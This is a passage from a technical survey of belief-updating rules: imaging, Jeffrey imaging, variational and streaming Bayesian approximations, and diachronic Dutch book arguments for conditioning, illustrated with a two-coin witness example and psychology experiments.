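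Joyce proposed in 2010 that when several A-worlds are equally near to a world, its probability should be divided among them in proportion to the probability they already have. This rule is called *proportional imaging*. Eva and Hartmann give the example of Ettie, who has a credence of 0.4 in fish and chips for dinner, 0.2 in tofu and chips, and 0.4 in rice and beans. She sees her father peeling potatoes and rules out the rice. Dividing its 0.4 evenly would give fish 0.6 and tofu 0.4, although she has learned nothing that favours tofu. Proportional imaging gives fish 2/3 and tofu 1/3, as conditioning does.

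Conditioning and proportional imaging always agree if all the A-worlds are equally near to every other world. Dividing the probability evenly among those A-worlds instead gives the same result as Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule for certain evidence, which gave a credence of 0.7 in a match. Proportional imaging is more plausible than even division, but the way it transfers probability depends on the prior, so by Gärdenfors's theorem it cannot preserve mixtures.

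Imaging may still help with one kind of learning, where the agent has wrongly given the truth a credence of zero. *Imaginary Kinematics* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) gives the example of Celeste, who is sure that all swans are white or grey. She sees black birds that look like swans on a lake, and a sailor tells her that people have spotted black swans nearby. She should worry, because swans are often aggressive and the other black birds on the lake are mostly tame. Neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can use the sailor's news, but a form of imaging can move some of her credence from worlds with a white or grey swan to similar worlds with a black one, though she still has to decide how much to move.

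### Supposing something to be more likely

Imaging on A makes A certain. *Jeffrey imaging* is the natural extension to uncertain inputs, just as Jeffrey's rule extends conditioning. To set the credence in A to q, the agent images on A, images separately on not-A, and averages the results with weights q and 1 − q.

Eva and Hartmann test this extension with the requirement that if A entails B, becoming more confident of A shouldn't make the agent less confident of B. For example, someone who decides to play football makes it more likely that she will play football or basketball. Jeffrey's rule passes the test when the partition is just A and not-A. Jeffrey imaging fails it, even for the argument "A; if A then B; therefore B". Both premises are true only in worlds where A and B are both true. In the table, the agent raises her credence in the premises from 0.10 to 0.11. Imaging on their negation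 divides the probability of "A and B" evenly between the two worlds that differ from it in one respect.

| | Prior | Imaged on the premises | Imaged on their negation | Average, weighted 0.11 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 |
| A, not B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| B, not A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.757 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Total for B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.867 |

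The conclusion's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.867. Dividing the 0.10 differently doesn't solve the problem. If all of it goes to "B, not A", the probability of B can never fall, but the probability of A can, and A also follows from the premises. Eva and Hartmann proved that every transfer function that doesn't depend on the prior fails for some credences.

Proportional imaging passes in this example. It sends most of the 0.10 to "B, not A", which was much more probable than the other neighbour, and B rises to 0.906. In 2017 Eva and Hartmann stated a general guarantee that proportional imaging never lowers the conclusion's probability if, for every world where the premises are true, the conclusion is true in at least one of the nearest worlds where they are false. Their later paper contains a counterexample. Four worlds have probabilities 0.30, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.40, and the nearest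 alternatives to the first are the second and the fourth. The agent raises the probability of the first world from 0.30 to 0.35. The conclusion "not the fourth world" follows from being in the first world and is also true in the second, so the condition holds, but the conclusion's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.5775.

Jeffrey imaging can change an agent's other credences even when she sets a proposition to the probability it already has. In the table's example, setting the premises to their current 0.10 lowers her credence in B to 0.865. In the coin example, setting "same" to its current 0.5 lowers her credence that the witness was right from 0.9 to 0.5. This would make sense if the prankster always replaced the card and tossed a third coin to decide what to write. Jeffrey imaging describes a world in which someone intervenes whether the proposition turns out true or false, which is a much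 stronger supposition than that the proposition is slightly more likely.

An agent who wants to make only the smaller supposition could image part of her credence and leave the rest unchanged. Moving one-ninetieth of each world's probability to the nearest world where the premises are true raises the probability of the premises to 0.11 and that of B to 0.901. This procedure can't lower the probability of anything that follows from the premises, because it never moves probability out of a world where they are true.

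### Do people image?

Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, looked for imaging in people's answers to the Monty Hall puzzle, which has the same structure as the three prisoners story. A ball is in one of three tubes. The participant chooses a tube, and the experimenter, who knows where the ball is, opens one of the other two and shows that it is empty. The probability that the ball is in the chosen tube is still 1/3, but almost everyone answers 1/2. Baratgin and Politzer propose that people treat the opened tube as removed from the problem, then picture a new problem with two tubes and rescale the probabilities. Baratgin and Politzer class this procedure as a special case of general imaging.

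In the first experiment, 22 of the 23 students given the standard version answered 1/2. The other 24 students first heard only that at least one of the two remaining tubes was empty, which they could have worked out for themselves, yet 11 of them already moved to 1/2. In the second experiment, 100 students saw both the standard version and one in which the experimenter said he would pick an empty tube from all three. Nearly all answered 1/2 each time, and 76 judged the two problems the same.

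The third experiment made the experimenter's choice visible. The ball fell through one of three tubes into a box hidden behind a screen. In two of the three versions the chosen tube was forked, so that a ball in it could land in either of two boxes, each of which also had a straight tube leading to it. The same 24 people, all with some knowledge of probability, saw every version:

| What the experimenter did | Answered 1/3 | Answered 1/2 |
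|---|---|---|
| Three straight tubes: showed that one box was empty | 4% | 96% |
| Forked tube: showed that one box was empty | 79% | 8% |
| Forked tube: took away a straight tube | 0% | 100% |

A replication with 19 computer science students gave similar results, with 84% answering 1/3 in the second version. So most people can find the answer conditioning gives when they can see how the evidence arises.

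It is less clear that people are imaging in the other versions. The ball had already fallen when the experimenter took a tube away, and removing a tube cannot change which one it fell through. If he always removes a tube that the ball missed, the correct answer is still 1/3. People would also get 1/2 by conditioning in the naive space on "the ball did not fall through that tube". Baratgin and Politzer acknowledge that their rule gives the same result as conditioning when there is only one level of belief, as in that space.

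Their fourth experiment, with twelve people, separates the possibilities better because the tubes were not equally likely. The chosen tube had a probability of 1/4, the one that stayed in play 1/2, and the eliminated one 1/4. Conditioning that accounts for the experimenter's choice gives the chosen tube 1/5. Imaging gives it 3/8 if the eliminated tube's probability is split evenly between the other two, and 1/4 if all of it goes to the other unchosen tube. That second transfer would have given the correct answer, 1/3, if the tubes had been equally likely. In the standard version, eleven of the twelve people answered 1/3, which is the result of naive conditioning and of some forms of imaging.

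## What does a variational update compute, and where does it go wrong?

An agent who uses a variational update accepts that conditioning gives the right answer, and looks for the distribution closest to that answer among those she can compute. She has to measure how close a candidate is without first computing the posterior, which is possible because the posterior is also the solution to a minimisation problem.

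### Conditioning as minimisation

Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, and P(E|w) the likelihood of the evidence in that world. For any distribution Q over the worlds, define a cost:

C(Q) = Σ Q(w) (−ln P(E|w)) + D(Q‖P).

The first term is large if Q favours worlds where the evidence was improbable. The second is large if Q is far from the prior. Combining the logarithms gives

C(Q) = Σ Q(w) ln( Q(w) / (P(w) P(E|w)) )

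= D(Q‖posterior) − ln P(E),

because P(w)P(E|w) equals P(E) times the posterior probability of w. The term −ln P(E) is the same for every Q, and the relative entropy is zero only if Q is the posterior. So conditioning minimises the cost, and the extra cost of any other Q is exactly its relative entropy to the posterior. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, trace this result back to 1975, to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988.

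A variational update minimises the same function, C(Q), but only over a family of distributions simple enough to handle. The agent never needs to compute P(E), the sum that made conditioning hard. Since relative entropy is never negative, −C(Q) is at most ln P(E), so statisticians call −C(Q) the *evidence lower bound*. Raising this bound brings Q closer to the posterior, but the agent cannot tell how close Q is, because the gap depends on P(E).

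With two coins, P(E) is easy to compute. After the report "same", the costs of four distributions over the coins are:

| | Expected −ln likelihood | D(Q‖prior) | Cost | D(Q‖posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Independent, heads at 0.75 for both | 0.929 | 0.262 | 1.191 | 0.498 |
| Independent, heads at 0.5 for both | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Certain of two heads | 0.105 | 1.386 | 1.492 | 0.799 |

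### The best independent answer

The most common choice is the *mean-field family*, the distributions that treat all unknowns as independent. Specifying such a distribution for a thousand coins takes a thousand numbers instead of 2^1000. For two coins, X and Y, the numbers are the credence a in heads on X and the credence b in heads on Y.

The exact posterior gives 0.45 to two heads, 0.45 to two tails and 0.05 to each mismatch. No independent distribution can do that. To find the best one, the agent adjusts one coin at a time. With b held fixed, the cost is lowest when the credence in each side of X is proportional to the exponential of an average log-probability, which she takes over Y:

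- for heads on X, the average is b ln 0.225 + (1 − b) ln 0.025;
- for tails on X, it is b ln 0.025 + (1 − b) ln 0.225.

The difference between the two is (2b − 1) ln 9, so the new odds of heads on X are 9^(2b−1). The update for Y is the same with a in place of b.

Suppose she starts with b = 0.6. The odds for X are then 9^0.2, or 1.55, so a = 0.608. Using this to update Y gives b = 0.617, the next update of X gives a = 0.625, and both credences rise slowly towards 0.75. They settle there because a credence of 0.75 in one variable gives odds of 9^0.5, or 3:1, for the other, which is again a credence of 0.75. If she starts with b = 0.4, both credences fall to 0.25, which is an equally good answer. If she starts with b = 0.5, both credences stay at 0.5, which is slightly worse than the other two answers.

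So the agent ends up 75% confident that X landed heads or 75% confident that it landed tails, depending on her starting guess, even though the report is no evidence for either. Her credence in a match is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, when it should be 0.9.

The result also depends oddly on the witness's reliability. If the witness is right less than about 88% of the time, the symmetric answer is the best independent one, and the report changes nothing. If a second, equally reliable witness also says "same", the best independent answer puts both coins at 0.986. The agent is then nearly certain of two heads, though the exact credence in heads on X is still 0.5. With an infallible witness, she would have to be certain of two heads or of two tails. Any other independent distribution gives some probability to a mismatch, which the posterior rules out, so its relative entropy to the posterior is infinite.

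Minimum relative entropy updating never gives two equally good answers. Like the variational update, it minimises a relative entropy with Q as the first argument, but its constraints fix averages, so any mixture of two distributions that meet the constraints also meets them. The permitted set is therefore convex, and a strictly convex function has only one minimum on it. The mean-field family is not convex, because mixing two of its members can make the coins dependent. An even mixture of the 0.75 answer and the 0.25 answer does this, so it lies outside the family, even though its relative entropy of 0.268 puts it much closer to the posterior than either answer.

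With a thousand coins and a witness for every pair, the junction-tree algorithm is infeasible, but a variational update of one coin takes a sum of 999 terms, and one pass through all the coins takes about a million. The quantity being minimized never rises from one update to the next, but the agent may still stop at a point that is not the best in the family. By Dagum and Luby's theorem, no fast method can guarantee that her credences are close to the exact ones.

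### Reversing the divergence

The agent could instead minimise the relative entropy in the other direction, D(posterior‖Q). The best independent distribution then gives each coin its exact posterior credence, which here is 0.5. Its divergence is 0.368, compared with 0.656 for the 0.75 answer. She is now right about each coin separately, but her credence in a match is back at 0.5, where it was before the report.

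This version requires the exact credence for each coin, which she often can't compute. *Expectation propagation*, which grew out of work by Opper and Winther in 2000 and Minka in 2001, avoids this problem by taking one piece of evidence at a time. It combines the exact likelihood of that evidence with a simple approximation of everything else, then finds a simple approximation with the same averages as the result.

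The two directions fail differently when the posterior has several separate peaks. If Q comes first, the approximation tends to cover one peak and miss the others, which makes it overconfident. If the posterior comes first, the approximation has to cover all the peaks and may put most of its probability between them, where the posterior is low. Knoblauch and colleagues show something similar with a hundred observations from an even mixture of two bell curves whose centres are unknown. Swapping the two centres doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the posterior has two peaks. A fit using Rényi's α-divergence, a different measure of distance to the posterior, centred on a pair of values that was worse than any nearby pair, and it predicted the data poorly. The standard variational update settled on one peak and, when the centres were well apart, predicted almost as well as the exact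 posterior.

Choosing one peak did no harm there because the peaks differ only in which curve has which label. In the coin example, one peak is two heads and the other is two tails, so the choice matters to an agent who has to bet on X.

### Yesterday's approximation as today's prior

When evidence keeps arriving, the agent can rerun the minimisation on everything she has learned so far, but this typically means storing all the past data and restarting the optimiser each time (Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan 2019, *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference*). In *streaming* versions, she instead treats her last approximation as the prior, updates it on the new evidence, and replaces the result with the nearest member of the family. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick, Boyd and Wibisono 2013) develops a general framework of this kind for data sets too large or too open-ended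 to process at once.

The price is order independence. Suppose the agent learns that the witness said "same" and also sees that X is heads:

| Order | Credence in heads on Y |
|---|---|
| Exact conditioning, either order | 0.9 |
| Streaming, X first, then the report | 0.9 |
| Streaming, report first, both coins settled at 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Streaming, report first, both coins settled at 0.25 | 0.25 |

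An independent distribution can represent everything she knows if she sees X first. But if she hears the report first, she has to discard the link between the coins before she can use it. In the last row she thinks Y is probably tails, even though X is heads and a witness who is right 90% of the time said the coins match.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) points out that error enters a streaming update only through this replacement step. If the list of hypotheses is finite and the family contains every distribution over them, the step changes nothing, so the update is exact.

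Errors need not build up, even when every update introduces a new one. In *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, Lee, Choi and Chae (2025) studied streaming updates that use normal approximations with correlations allowed. They assumed that the model is true and well behaved, and that data arrive in batches. For a fixed number of unknowns, the final approximation becomes indistinguishable from the full posterior if the batch size is much larger than the fourth power of the logarithm of the total number of observations. If the number of unknowns grows with the data, the batch size has to be much larger than the cube of the number of unknowns.

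Lee and colleagues conjecture that the result fails when observations arrive one at a time. They have no proof, but in their experiments, estimates made this way were clearly less precise than estimates from all the data together. The theorem also covers only the final distribution. An agent who makes predictions throughout needs the error to stay small at every step, as *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) stresses, because errors along the way affect her regret.

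### More data

With enough data, many variational posteriors concentrate near the truth. *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main earlier results. Wang and Blei (2019) showed that in a class of models with hidden variables, the variational posterior approaches a normal distribution around the true parameters. Zhang and Gao (2020) worked out how fast it converges when the prior puts enough probability near the truth and the data can distinguish the truth from alternatives. Alquier and Ridgway (2020) obtained guarantees for tempered posteriors, which reduce the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power below 1.

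These theorems make various assumptions about the model or the family. Nguyen and colleagues found a condition that does not. If the exact posterior concentrates on the truth, and the relative entropy from the approximation to the posterior stays below some fixed bound as the data grow, then the approximation concentrates on the truth too. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any event A with posterior probability p:

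Q(A) ≤ (D(Q‖posterior) + 1) / ln(1/p).

For example, if the divergence is 0.5 and the posterior assigns some error a probability of one in a million, the approximation assigns it at most 1.5/13.8, or about 11%. This bound is weak, but it goes to zero as the posterior probability does.

Without the bound on the divergence, an approximation can fail to reach the truth. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that stays concentrated on the wrong value even though its divergence from the posterior grows as slowly as one likes. But the bound is stricter than necessary, because an approximation with the right centre can still reach the truth when it shrinks more slowly than the posterior and its divergence grows without limit.

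The theorem's other assumption is that the exact posterior concentrates on a single answer. This fails if independent witnesses keep reporting that two coins show the same face. The exact posterior approaches even odds between two heads and two tails, while the mean-field answer approaches certainty in one of them. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the theorem doesn't apply because the reports never distinguish the two cases.

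A variational update can get the centre of the posterior right but its spread wrong. In the earlier case with many pairs, the witness says "same" for 80% of them, so the best estimate of the proportion of matches is 0.875. With a thousand pairs, the exact posterior for that proportion has a standard deviation of about 0.016. A variational update that treats the proportion as independent of which pairs match has the same centre but a standard deviation of only 0.010.

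*On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) derives the general result that, for a true proportion β and n observations, the variational variance approaches β(1 − β)/n. An agent who had looked at every pair of coins herself would have the same variance, so the approximation leaves out the uncertainty from relying on the witness. More data do not fix this, because the variational and exact standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

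### A belief in its own right?

Knoblauch and colleagues reject the view, used so far, that the exact posterior is the standard and every departure from it is an error. They argue that anyone who accepts the exact posterior has accepted the objective function it minimises. Someone who can only hold beliefs from a restricted family should therefore want the member that minimises it within that family, and the variational update finds that member. They prefer to regard the result as a belief "in its own right", which is also a good approximation to the exact posterior if the family is rich enough. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, went further and called it irrational to choose any other member.

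In *generalised variational inference*, the agent chooses all three parts of the problem: a loss function, a measure of distance from the prior, and a family of distributions. She can change the loss if she distrusts her likelihoods, change the distance if she distrusts her prior, and choose a family that suits her computing power. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) places the method in a growing field called generalised Bayes or post-Bayes.

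The exact posterior solves many minimisation problems, including minimising D(posterior‖Q), and these recommend different members of a restricted family. This weakens the argument from the cost function. In the 2019 version, the reply is that such problems are circular because they are defined using the posterior, while the variational cost needs only the prior and the likelihood. That is a good reason to find the cost useful, but it doesn't show that conditioning is right because it minimises that cost.

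Someone who conditions for the sake of accuracy, however, should have left both coins at 0.5. Under the exact posterior, the 0.75 answer has an expected Brier penalty over the four coin outcomes that is 0.04 higher than the symmetric answer's, and it also does worse on the logarithmic score.

In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) raise a related doubt about Zellner's reading of D(Q‖posterior) as the information an update loses. On that reading, every rule other than conditioning loses information, even one whose result is more concentrated around the truth. They conclude that Bayes' rule is unique in Zellner's argument because of his choice of measure. Their remedy is to replace probabilities with possibility functions, whose maximum, rather than their sum, must be 1.

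Another objection comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), who also allow any loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. For example, an agent interested only in the median of some quantity could use the distance between her estimate and each observation, without modelling the rest of the data. But they require updates to be coherent, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating once on the sum of the two losses. They prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be relative entropy, so the update multiplies the prior by exp(−loss) and rescales.

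The streaming update on the coins fails this test. It gives 0.75 when the agent takes in the two facts one at a time in one order, and 0.9 when she takes them in together. Knoblauch and colleagues accept such failures. They say that coherence is a reasonable demand only if the agent's prior expresses her beliefs exactly and she has unlimited computing power.

Coherence has two requirements, and a limited agent can choose which to meet. The order of the evidence should not matter, and yesterday's beliefs together with today's evidence should be enough to determine today's beliefs. An agent who keeps all her data and reruns the minimisation each time meets the first requirement, apart from ties and failures of the optimiser, but her beliefs no longer summarise what she has learned. A streaming agent meets only the second. Knoblauch and colleagues are right that lack of computing power can excuse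 either failure, but the result can still be a poor summary of the evidence, as the agent who expects tails on Y shows. In their own example, the posterior is centred on 0 and the family has only two members, centred on −100 and 100, so calling the best member an approximation means nothing.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, try to settle part of the dispute by separating two things that statisticians call posteriors. A *belief posterior* is a conditional credence under a joint probability model. A *decision posterior* is a randomised rule for choosing an action or parameter value, and the agent picks this rule because it does best by some criterion. They prove that the multiplicative update of Bissiri and colleagues yields a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

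Decision posteriors have a separate justification, which assumes that the agent trades expected loss against a penalty from a broad class of divergences. It also requires that independent subproblems with separate losses have independent solutions, much like the strong reading of Shore and Johnson's axiom of system independence. Relative entropy is the only penalty in that class that meets this requirement. Such an agent is not an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, who would put all the probability on the best option instead of spreading it.

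A variational update fits the second description better. The agent uses a criterion to choose it from the options her computing power allows, and it need not match her conditional credences under any model she accepts. On this view, 0.75 for heads can be a sensible setting for a device that has to treat the coins as independent, even if the witness's report doesn't support it as a credence.

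## When can a bookmaker profit from an agent who does not condition?

An agent who trades at a price of 0.75 can lose money, whether 0.75 is her credence or only a useful setting. A well-known argument for conditioning is based on such losses. David Lewis worked it out in 1972, and Paul Teller published it the next year with Lewis's permission. It assumes that an agent will buy or sell a ticket paying £1 if A is true, for a price in pounds equal to her current credence in A. A *diachronic Dutch book* is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable to her when offered, that together lose her money whatever happens. The bookmaker is not allowed to know more than she does.

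### Lewis's bets

Suppose the agent plans to image on whatever the witness says. Her credence in a match conditional on "same" is 0.9 now, but it will be 0.5 after she hears "same". The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Before the report, he sells her a ticket for £0.90 that pays £1 if the coins match. He will refund the price if the witness says "different".
2. He also sells her the mirror image for £0.90, a ticket that pays £1 if the coins differ, with a refund if the witness says "same".
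3. After the report, he refunds one ticket and buys the other back for £0.50, which is now her price for it.

She has lost £0.40 before anyone uncovers the coins. She thought £0.90 was a fair price for the first ticket because it pays the same as two ordinary bets combined, each of which she values at £0.45. One pays £1 if the coins match and the witness says "same", and the other pays £0.90 if the witness says "different".

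The bookmaker can profit even if she departs from conditioning after only one of the reports. Suppose she images on "same" but conditions on "different". He replaces the mirror-image ticket with a side bet that costs £0.20 and pays £0.40 if the witness says "same". After "same", she loses £0.40 on the first ticket and gains £0.20 on the side bet. After "different", she gets her refund on the first ticket and loses £0.20 on the side bet. She therefore loses £0.20 in either case. In general, the sure loss is P(E) times the gap between her planned credence and the conditional one. If her planned credence is higher than the conditional one, he buys where he would have sold.

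Lewis thought these bets revealed a contradiction. Buying the refundable ticket has the same outcome as planning to buy an ordinary ticket if and when the witness says "same". The agent values the refundable ticket at £0.90 but plans to value the ordinary one at £0.50 after hearing "same", so she puts two values on the same transaction.

### Why conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are safe

Gallow reports in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: no bookmaker can do this to an agent who conditions. This follows from the martingale property. Any bet she accepts after learning Eᵢ has an expected profit of at least zero under P(·|Eᵢ). Weighting these expectations by P(Eᵢ) and summing them gives the expected profit under her prior, which is therefore also at least zero. Bets that lost money in every world would have a negative expected profit.

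Skyrms extended both halves of the argument to Jeffrey's rule by adding a second stage. An experience first changes the agent's credences in "same" and "different", and then someone reveals which is true. By Lewis's argument, she must condition on that revelation. If the answer is "same", her final credence in a match will therefore equal her credence in a match conditional on "same" after the first stage. If that conditional credence is no longer 0.9, the bookmaker can trade a refundable ticket with her before the experience and reverse the trade at the end, so her update has to be rigid. Brad Armendt's 1980 version has no second stage, but his agent needs credences about which experience she will have.

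Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule is not rigid, and the bookmaker doesn't need the second stage to profit from an agent who follows it. Suppose the agent will hear a muffled word that raises her credence in either "same" or "different" to 0.8. Under the additive rule, her credence that the witness was right falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in both cases. The bookmaker sells her a £1 bet that the witness was right for £0.90 and buys it back for £0.80 after she hears the word.

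### If the bookmaker doesn't know the plan

The bookmaker must know whether the agent's new credence will be too high or too low in order to choose the right side of each bet. Suppose that after "same" she picks at random between 0.8 and 1. If he has sold her the refundable ticket for £0.90 and she picks 1, she wants £1 for it. Gallow accepts that agents without a fixed plan can avoid a sure loss in this way, so the argument needs a separate premise that rational agents have a fixed plan. But randomness helps her only if her picks can fall on both sides of 0.9; if she picks at random between 0.6 and 0.8, he profits every time.

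The bookmaker's profit also depends on timing. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, point out that he may have no chance to buy his ticket back if the proposition she bets on is settled before the evidence arrives.

### If the possible evidence overlaps

Lewis's argument assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition. Gallow proves that when they overlap in certain ways, a bookmaker can exploit an agent because she conditions.

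Suppose the agent knows that at least one of two coins, X and Y, landed heads, and she gives probability 1/3 each to both being heads, only X being heads, and only Y being heads. She will learn either that X is heads or that Y is heads, but not both, even if both are true. If she conditions on what she learns, her credence that both are heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. The bookmaker buys from her, for £0.33, a ticket that pays £1 if both are heads, and later sells it back to her for £0.50.

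Jeffrey's rule has the same weakness. If she will either hear a muffled word that raises "same" to 0.8 or get a glimpse that raises a match to 0.6, then her credence in both together will rise from 0.45 to either 0.72 or 0.54. The bookmaker can therefore guarantee a profit of at least £0.09.

Matthias Hild, like Schoenfield, holds that she should condition on the proposition that she *learned* that X is heads. If a friend tells her about one coin that landed heads, choosing at random when both did, the probability of two heads given that he named X is still 1/3, and the bookmaker gains nothing. Gallow objects that this changes the case. If an agent can be certain which proposition she learned, that is her strongest evidence, and her possible pieces of evidence form a partition after all. The hard cases are those where she cannot be certain which proposition she learned, and Timothy Williamson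 has argued that inexact perception produces them.

Gallow also describes an object that is green or blue and a cube or a sphere, but not a blue cube. A participant in an experiment will either see its colour or feel its shape. Beforehand, a truthful friend tells her one of three things:

- she will learn that it is green or learn that it is blue;
- she will learn that it is green or learn that it is a sphere;
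- she will learn that it is a cube or learn that it is a sphere.

After the first or third message, her possible evidence forms a partition, so she must condition to be safe from the bookmaker. If the right response to evidence depends only on her prior and on what she learns, then after the second message she must treat "green" as she would after the first, and "sphere" as she would after the third. But then her credence in a green sphere would rise whatever she learned, and the bookmaker could exploit her. So either it can be rational to be exploitable, or the right response also depends on what else she might have learned. Gallow concludes that the argument cannot support conditioning as people usually understand it, as a rule whose only inputs are the prior and the evidence.

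This matters little to an agent who can track how her evidence reached her, since she can condition on that information. A limited agent may have to work in Grünwald and Halpern's naive space, which omits it.

### If the evidence can be false

Suppose the witness says "different" but the agent mishears and becomes certain that the witness said "same". The agent has already bought both refundable tickets, and she now sells a ticket that pays if the coins match for £0.50. Because the witness said "different", the bookmaker must refund the first ticket, while the second still stands. If the coins differ, she makes £0.10 on the second ticket and keeps the £0.50, so Lewis's bets no longer guarantee that she loses money.

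Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, proved that agents who break the rule are still vulnerable to a sure loss when the evidence may be false. In the example, the bookmaker needs only one more bet to guarantee a profit. The agent is certain of "same", so she will promise him £1 if the witness said "different", for nothing in return. If the witness did say "different", her gain of £0.60 becomes a loss of £0.40, and she now loses at least that much in every case. An agent who conditions would make the same promise, but it costs her nothing if she heard correctly.

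### If the bets are on conditionals

Suppose a fair die has landed, and consider the claim that if it landed on a low number (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2. The natural credence in this claim is 1/3. After learning that the number was even, the natural credence is 1, because 2 is the only low even number. Conditioning cannot produce this change, because the probability of an even number is 1/2, so conditioning on it can raise a credence of 1/3 to at most (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

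*Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* (McNamara and Zhang, 2024) begins with a set of bets on which an agent who gives the natural answers seems to lose money. The agent buys a $25 bet on "even" for $11. She receives $10 for selling a $30 bet that the number is even and the conditional is true. If the number is even, she then pays $25 for a $30 bet on the conditional.

| | Even, conditional true | Even, conditional false | Odd |
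|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +14 | +14 | −11 |
| Second bet | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Third bet | +5 | −25 | not offered |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The middle column includes a loss of $25 on the third bet. But before learning anything, the agent may already be certain that *if* the number is even, then if it is low it is 2. She is then certain that she won't lose the third bet if the bookmaker offers it, so she would expect to make $29 in the middle column. Lewis's argument assumes that a plan to bet on B if A turns out true has the same payoffs as a particular set of bets on "A and B" and on A. McNamara and Zhang deny this when B contains an "if".

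They instead assume that the plan is equivalent to a bet on "if A, then B", conditional on A. They then prove that an agent whose credences are coherent at each time is safe exactly when her new credence in B equals her old credence in "if A, then B", conditional on A. On most theories, this is the same as ordinary conditioning for propositions without conditionals, so the result doesn't help someone who images on the witness's report and bets on a match.

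### Does the loss reveal a mistake?

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos doubt that bets bear on belief at all. Anyone can avoid a sure loss by posting coherent odds, whatever she privately thinks. A sensible bettor would want a return on money tied up until the bet is settled, so the prices she would pay for bets on A and on not-A should add up to less than 1. They regard insuring against bookmakers who will probably never turn up as "paranoia, not rationality".

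Lewis's diagnosis answers the last complaint, because an agent who gives one transaction two values has made a mistake even if nobody takes advantage of it. But the diagnosis does not show which of the two values she should change. As Bacchus and colleagues observe, an agent who knows her future odds can protect herself by adjusting her present ones. For example, the agent who plans to image could stop trusting the witness and set her prior credence that the witness is right to 0.5. Pettigrew and Briggs's accuracy argument leaves the same choice open.

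In their best example, an agent thinks that two runners will almost certainly tie and gives each the same tiny chance of winning. She then learns only that one of them won. On reflection, she decides that she gave too little weight to motivation, and that the winner is probably the man who needed to win to save his dying daughter. Conditioning would have kept the two equally likely. Her change of mind seems reasonable, and Lewis's argument doesn't count against it, because she had no plan to change her mind in this way and the bookmaker could not have foreseen it.

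David Christensen objects that beliefs held at different times need not agree, because believing something on Monday and denying it on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that planning and inference require a person's earlier and later beliefs to cohere more than two strangers' beliefs do. Conditioning lets an agent change its beliefs, but rules out plans to change them in ways that make no sense to the agent now.

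Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that the agent would foresee the loss and, knowing that she will sell for £0.50, should refuse to pay £0.90. Skyrms, in *A mistake in dynamic coherence arguments?* (1993), replies that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake, and both Briggs and Rescorla find this convincing. In the coin example, the bookmaker can still profit from an agent who looks ahead by offering the later trade whether or not she takes the earlier one. She then expects to sell a £1 bet for £0.50 after either report, even if she refuses the refundable tickets. The tickets cost £0.89 each, less than they are worth by her present credences, so she buys them and loses £0.39 for certain.

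Maher also points out that a faulty update can be better than no update, which matters more for limited agents. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You think there is a 90% chance that Persi, a magician, knows how the coin will land, but he is so persuasive that you would become certain of whatever he told you, which violates conditioning. Talking to him is still worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and if you don't talk to him you won't bet. Maher proves only that, other things being equal, an agent never does worse by avoiding such faults, and here you have no faultless way to learn what Persi knows.

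### The reflection principle

In 1984 van Fraassen used bets much like Lewis's to defend the *reflection principle*: an agent's credence in A, conditional on her future credence in A being r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property.

The principle has awkward consequences. One of Maher's examples is someone who is certain that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, but knows that after ten drinks she would be certain that she could. She thinks there is an even chance that she will get drunk tonight. The bookmaker offers her one bet now and another if she does get drunk, with payoffs in units of utility:

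| | Stays sober | Drunk, can drive safely | Drunk, cannot drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Second bet | not offered | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first bet has an expected profit of ½ by her sober credences, and the second has an expected profit of 1 by her drunken credences. She loses whatever happens, but she is surely right to distrust her drunken judgment. If this argument is flawed, Lewis's may be too.

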